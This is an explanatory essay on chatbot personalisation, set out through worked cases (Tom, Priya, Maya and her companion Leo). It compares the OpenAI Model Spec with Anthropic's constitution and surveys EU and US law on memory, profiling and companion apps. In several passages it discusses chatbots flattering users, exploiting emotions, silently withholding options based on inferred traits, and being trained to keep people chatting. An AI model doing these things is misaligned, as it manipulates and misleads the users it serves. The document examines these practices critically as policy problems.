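The better default depends on how many people want a feature and how much harm the wrong setting does. Suppose 600 of an app's 1,000 users want it to remember health topics and 400 don't, and only 5% of each group ever change the setting. If the feature starts on, 380 people have health topics remembered against their wishes. If it starts off, 570 people go without something they wanted. Starting with it off is better only if an unwanted memory does more than one and a half times as much harm as a missing one.

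For health facts, that comparison could go either way. Some people would hate to have their depression on file, but Tom is safer if his assistant remembers that he takes warfarin. The comparison is clearer for relationship-building features such as simulated emotion. These had no detectable benefit for emotional health in the month-long trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, so the average user would lose little if they were off by default. People who want a warm companion could still switch them on.

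The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is an example of a strict approach. The bill would forbid companies to offer certain "unsafe" chatbot features to any user until they had established that the user was an adult. These features include flattery, claims to have a personal relationship with the user, emotional appeals, and the use of personal or health information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

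The bill covers not just companion apps but any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in conversation, except tools that can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose such as customer service. ChatGPT would almost certainly be covered. A 17-year-old who mentioned a nut allergy on Monday couldn't rely on the assistant to take it into account on Wednesday. Adults would have to go through an age check, but companies would have to offer at least one method that avoids government ID or preserves anonymity.

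### Why these positions conflict

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people's immediate choices reflect what they would want after some thought. If they do, a company can learn from ratings without intervening further. But people favoured flattery in both PRISM-X and Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and enthusiasm for personalisation seemed to fade during Wang and colleagues' field study, which casts doubt on that assumption. A gap between first and later preferences is a reason to show people what a choice does and make it easy to reverse, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide which preference is real.

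The disagreement also depends on who gets hurt. If Tom asks for only comedies and misses a good thriller, that's his business. The argument for leaving him alone is weaker if the assistant's advice affects his sister, and weaker still if the user is 14 or in a crisis.

The hardest question is whether someone can consent to an influence they can't see. When Priya asks her assistant to skip the basics, she knows roughly what it will leave out, but a person who switches on "personalise my answers" has agreed to something much vaguer. They might welcome simpler explanations but object if the assistant hid expensive flights or party invitations.

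Asking people afterwards doesn't settle it either, because they can't know what they would otherwise have chosen, as in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Consent therefore seems adequate for influences that a user can describe in advance, such as shorter answers, but not for omissions based on a trait they don't know the system has inferred. Such omissions need either a separate question to the user or a rule that protects everyone.

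### What developers let users change

Companies already set their own limits on personalisation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system rules, the instructions of developers who build on the model, and the user's instructions. Guidelines come last and can give way to hints, including the user's history. An assistant that has inferred that Tom likes informal language can therefore relax a style guideline. OpenAI states that personalisation should never override anything ranked above guidelines.

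OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. The red lines, which include this limit on personalisation, are unchanged, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The new version does add rules on memory and context, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises:

- The model should not use a fact about someone merely because it is available.
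- It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference.
- It should distinguish what the user stated from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
- It should not claim to have deleted or forgotten something unless it knows this to be true.
- It should answer questions about how it used context fully and correctly.

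According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular political perspective, but the model also shouldn't infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear. This would rule out the slanted answer about rent caps.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. Operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can change its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the limits operators allow. The table compares the two documents.

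| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What users can change | Style, and the perspective of an answer if they ask | Default behaviour, within the operator's limits |
| What a guess about the user can change | Guidelines, but not explicit instructions | Whatever Claude judges reasonable, with a warning against unfounded assumptions about age |
| What companies building on the model can't change | Root and system rules | Basic protections for users, including one against manipulation |
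| What stays fixed for everyone | Root rules, such as those against helping to cause catastrophic harm | Hard constraints, such as never giving serious help with a biological weapon |

The protections for users matter most in companion apps, which are often built by one company on another's model. OpenAI requires its limit on personalisation only in its own consumer products and encourages other developers to follow it. Anthropic is stricter with operators, who may restrict what Claude discusses but may not have it exploit users' emotions to influence them against their own interests, or withhold information in ways that damage those interests. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why.

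That last protection works for topics an operator has forbidden. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude can tell a passenger that it can't discuss that topic. The protection doesn't help when Claude leaves out an option because of a guess about the user, since Claude may not notice that it has withheld anything.

Both companies try to respect what people would want on reflection, but in different ways. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that a model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but should not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. Askell and Carlsmith accept a user's reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, as a programmer would who wants code and not a lesson. They also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and not to encourage excessive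 use.

OpenAI's approach makes it harder for a model to overrule someone for their own good. Anthropic's gives Claude more room to notice that a lonely user is relying on it too much, but also more room to misjudge them. Rules are easier to check from outside. An auditor can test whether a model ever follows an inferred preference over an explicit instruction, but would struggle to test whether it behaved like a good friend. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they mostly prefer judgement because rules can't cover every situation.

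Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. One example described by KIberblick seems open to the same criticism. A user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in an email it drafts to her colleagues. Few people would disagree with that, but it is harder to say whether the model should mention alcohol-free bars when she asks for places to meet friends.

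Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution. KIberblick suggests testing the new rules by asking the model why it personalised an answer, but models' explanations of their own answers are often incomplete, so even a convincing reply is weak evidence that the model followed the rules.

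### Rights over personal data in the EU

European law is strongest on how companies handle personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers chatbot companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not established a proper legal basis for processing users' data.

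Personal data includes a stored inference such as "anxious about his health" as well as what Tom typed. That gives him several rights:

- **Access (Article 15).** Tom can ask for a copy of his data, along with the purposes for which the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company plans to keep it. The company normally has a month to reply.
- **Correction (Article 16).** He can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. This is simple for a wrong age and harder for "anxious", which the company could defend as an opinion. Tom can at least ask it to add a statement that he disagrees.
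- **Erasure (Article 17).** He can have data deleted in certain circumstances, for example if he withdraws the consent on which the company relied and it has no other legal ground for keeping it.
- **Portability (Article 20).** He can take data he provided to another service in a machine-readable form, if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpret this as including records of his activity but not inferences drawn from them.

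The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Data protection law may therefore apply to the model as well as the chat logs, but erasing one person's influence from a model is much harder than deleting their logs.

The GDPR also limits profiling, which it defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their health, interests or behaviour. If a company relies on its "legitimate interests" to profile Tom, he can object under Article 21, and it must stop profiling him unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If it uses his data for direct marketing, it must stop whenever he objects. If it relies on his consent, he can withdraw it. Article 9 adds protection for health, religion, political opinions and other sensitive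 matters, and companies generally need explicit consent to process data about them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveals these matters indirectly, so a company can't avoid the rule by inferring an illness the user never mentioned.

Article 22 of the GDPR usually won't help with personalised answers. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, including those based on profiling, but only when the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of a loan would count, but a suggestion to stay home on Saturday almost certainly wouldn't. The same limit affects explanations, because the GDPR's clearest right to meaningful information about a system's logic applies to such decisions.

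### EU rules on recommendations and manipulation

The Digital Services Act comes closest to letting people turn personalisation off. Under Article 27, online platforms must set out in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling.

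Most private chats fall outside these rules. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and makes it available to the public, and a conversation between Maya and her companion Leo is not public. The rules could cover a public gallery of characters inside a companion app, but not what a character then tells her in a private chat. The extra duty in Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. ChatGPT's search feature is a stronger candidate for designation than its ordinary chat, because the Act treats search engines as a separate category and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for that feature in 2025.

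The AI Act applies to chatbots more directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour by using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A system can break the rule through its effect even if distorting behaviour wasn't its objective, but it's less clear when a tactic that a model learned in training counts as "purposefully" manipulative.

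Under Article 50, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The article doesn't require a chatbot to reveal that it has personalised an answer.

| EU rule | Does it apply to a private companion chat? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR rights of access, correction, erasure and portability | Yes | Yes, since May 2018 |
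| GDPR limits on profiling | Yes, but Article 22 only for significant decisions | Yes, since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Usually not | Yes, since February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Usually not | Yes, for designated services |
| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes, since February 2025 |
| AI Act duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |

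### US rules on companion chatbots

American states have focused on reminding people that an AI companion isn't human and on preventing suicide. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog.

In New York, companies that offer AI companions must notify every user that they aren't communicating with a human. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice need not appear more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion partly by its use of information kept from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, but doesn't restrict how the companion uses that information.

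Under California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), companies must tell users that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human. Companies must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users in danger to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI regardless, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

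California's definition covers a system that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. That exclusion probably doesn't cover a general assistant like ChatGPT, which matters because many people use such assistants for companionship.

The two states enforce their rules differently. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue. Californians injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

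From July 2027, companies must also send California an annual report on how often they referred users to crisis services and on their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The law forbids them to include anything else, so the state will not learn from these reports whether companions flatter people, discourage them from seeing friends or try to stop them from leaving.

At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could clearly act against a company that promised not to use private chats for advertising and then did so. Hidden steering is harder to challenge, because to call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The FTC's 2025 orders to seven chatbot companies required information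 for a study and didn't penalise anyone. In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing possible risks to young users.

### Maya's missing option

Suppose Maya asks Leo how she could feel less lonely in her new city. The company's system has stored an inference that she is "socially anxious". Leo suggests a journal, a long walk and a film they can discuss together, but leaves out a weekly board-games evening near her flat that it would have mentioned to someone else. Maya has never told Leo that she wants to avoid groups.

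If she lives in France, she can demand a copy of her chats and of the note describing her as socially anxious. She can dispute the note and ask the company to delete it. Because social anxiety can be a medical condition, she has a good argument that the inference is health data. If it is, the company probably needed her explicit consent. A note like "prefers quiet evenings" would get much less protection, although it could lead to the same omission.

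She can export the chats to another companion, but the company doesn't have to include the inference. Leaving it out may be better, since the new companion would otherwise start with the same mistake. However, the new companion could still make the same guess from the chats.

If Maya lives in California, SB 243 gives her no right to see or correct any of this. The state's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, is more useful because it gives people rights to see, correct and delete personal information held by larger businesses. The Act's definition of personal information includes inferences used to build a profile of someone's preferences or psychological tendencies. New York's companion law would give her a daily reminder that Leo isn't human, which she already knows, but the reminder wouldn't mention the board games. Even a more relevant disclosure might not help much,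 as with the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment.

These rights depend on the company having a record. If the model inferred from the wording of Maya's question that she was anxious, and the estimate existed only in its activations while it wrote, there may be no record to copy, correct or delete.

Even with a complete copy of the note, Maya would struggle to prove that it caused the omission. She could ask for an explanation, but a list of weekend suggestions is unlikely to count as a significant automated decision under the GDPR. She could complain to a regulator under the AI Act, but one missing board-games evening isn't significant harm. Months of similar answers that cut her off from other people might be. Showing that would require many of her conversations and a comparison with Leo's answers to other users, and only the company could easily provide both.

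The law gives Maya reasonable access to some of the five things a full explanation should disclose, namely what the company has stored and inferred about her. It gives her much less information about what influenced a particular answer, what that answer left out, or whether Leo's training rewarded keeping her in the chat.

Lawmakers could narrow the gap by extending the Digital Services Act's option without profiling to chatbots. Maya could then press a button to get an answer that used neither her history nor any stored inference, and the board-games evening might appear. OpenAI's new Spec already sets the aim that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and a button would let them check. But if Leo's training favours answers that keep people talking, the board games could be missing with or without personalisation. To find that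 out, regulators or independent auditors would have to test what the model's training had rewarded, which none of these rights allows Maya to do herself.
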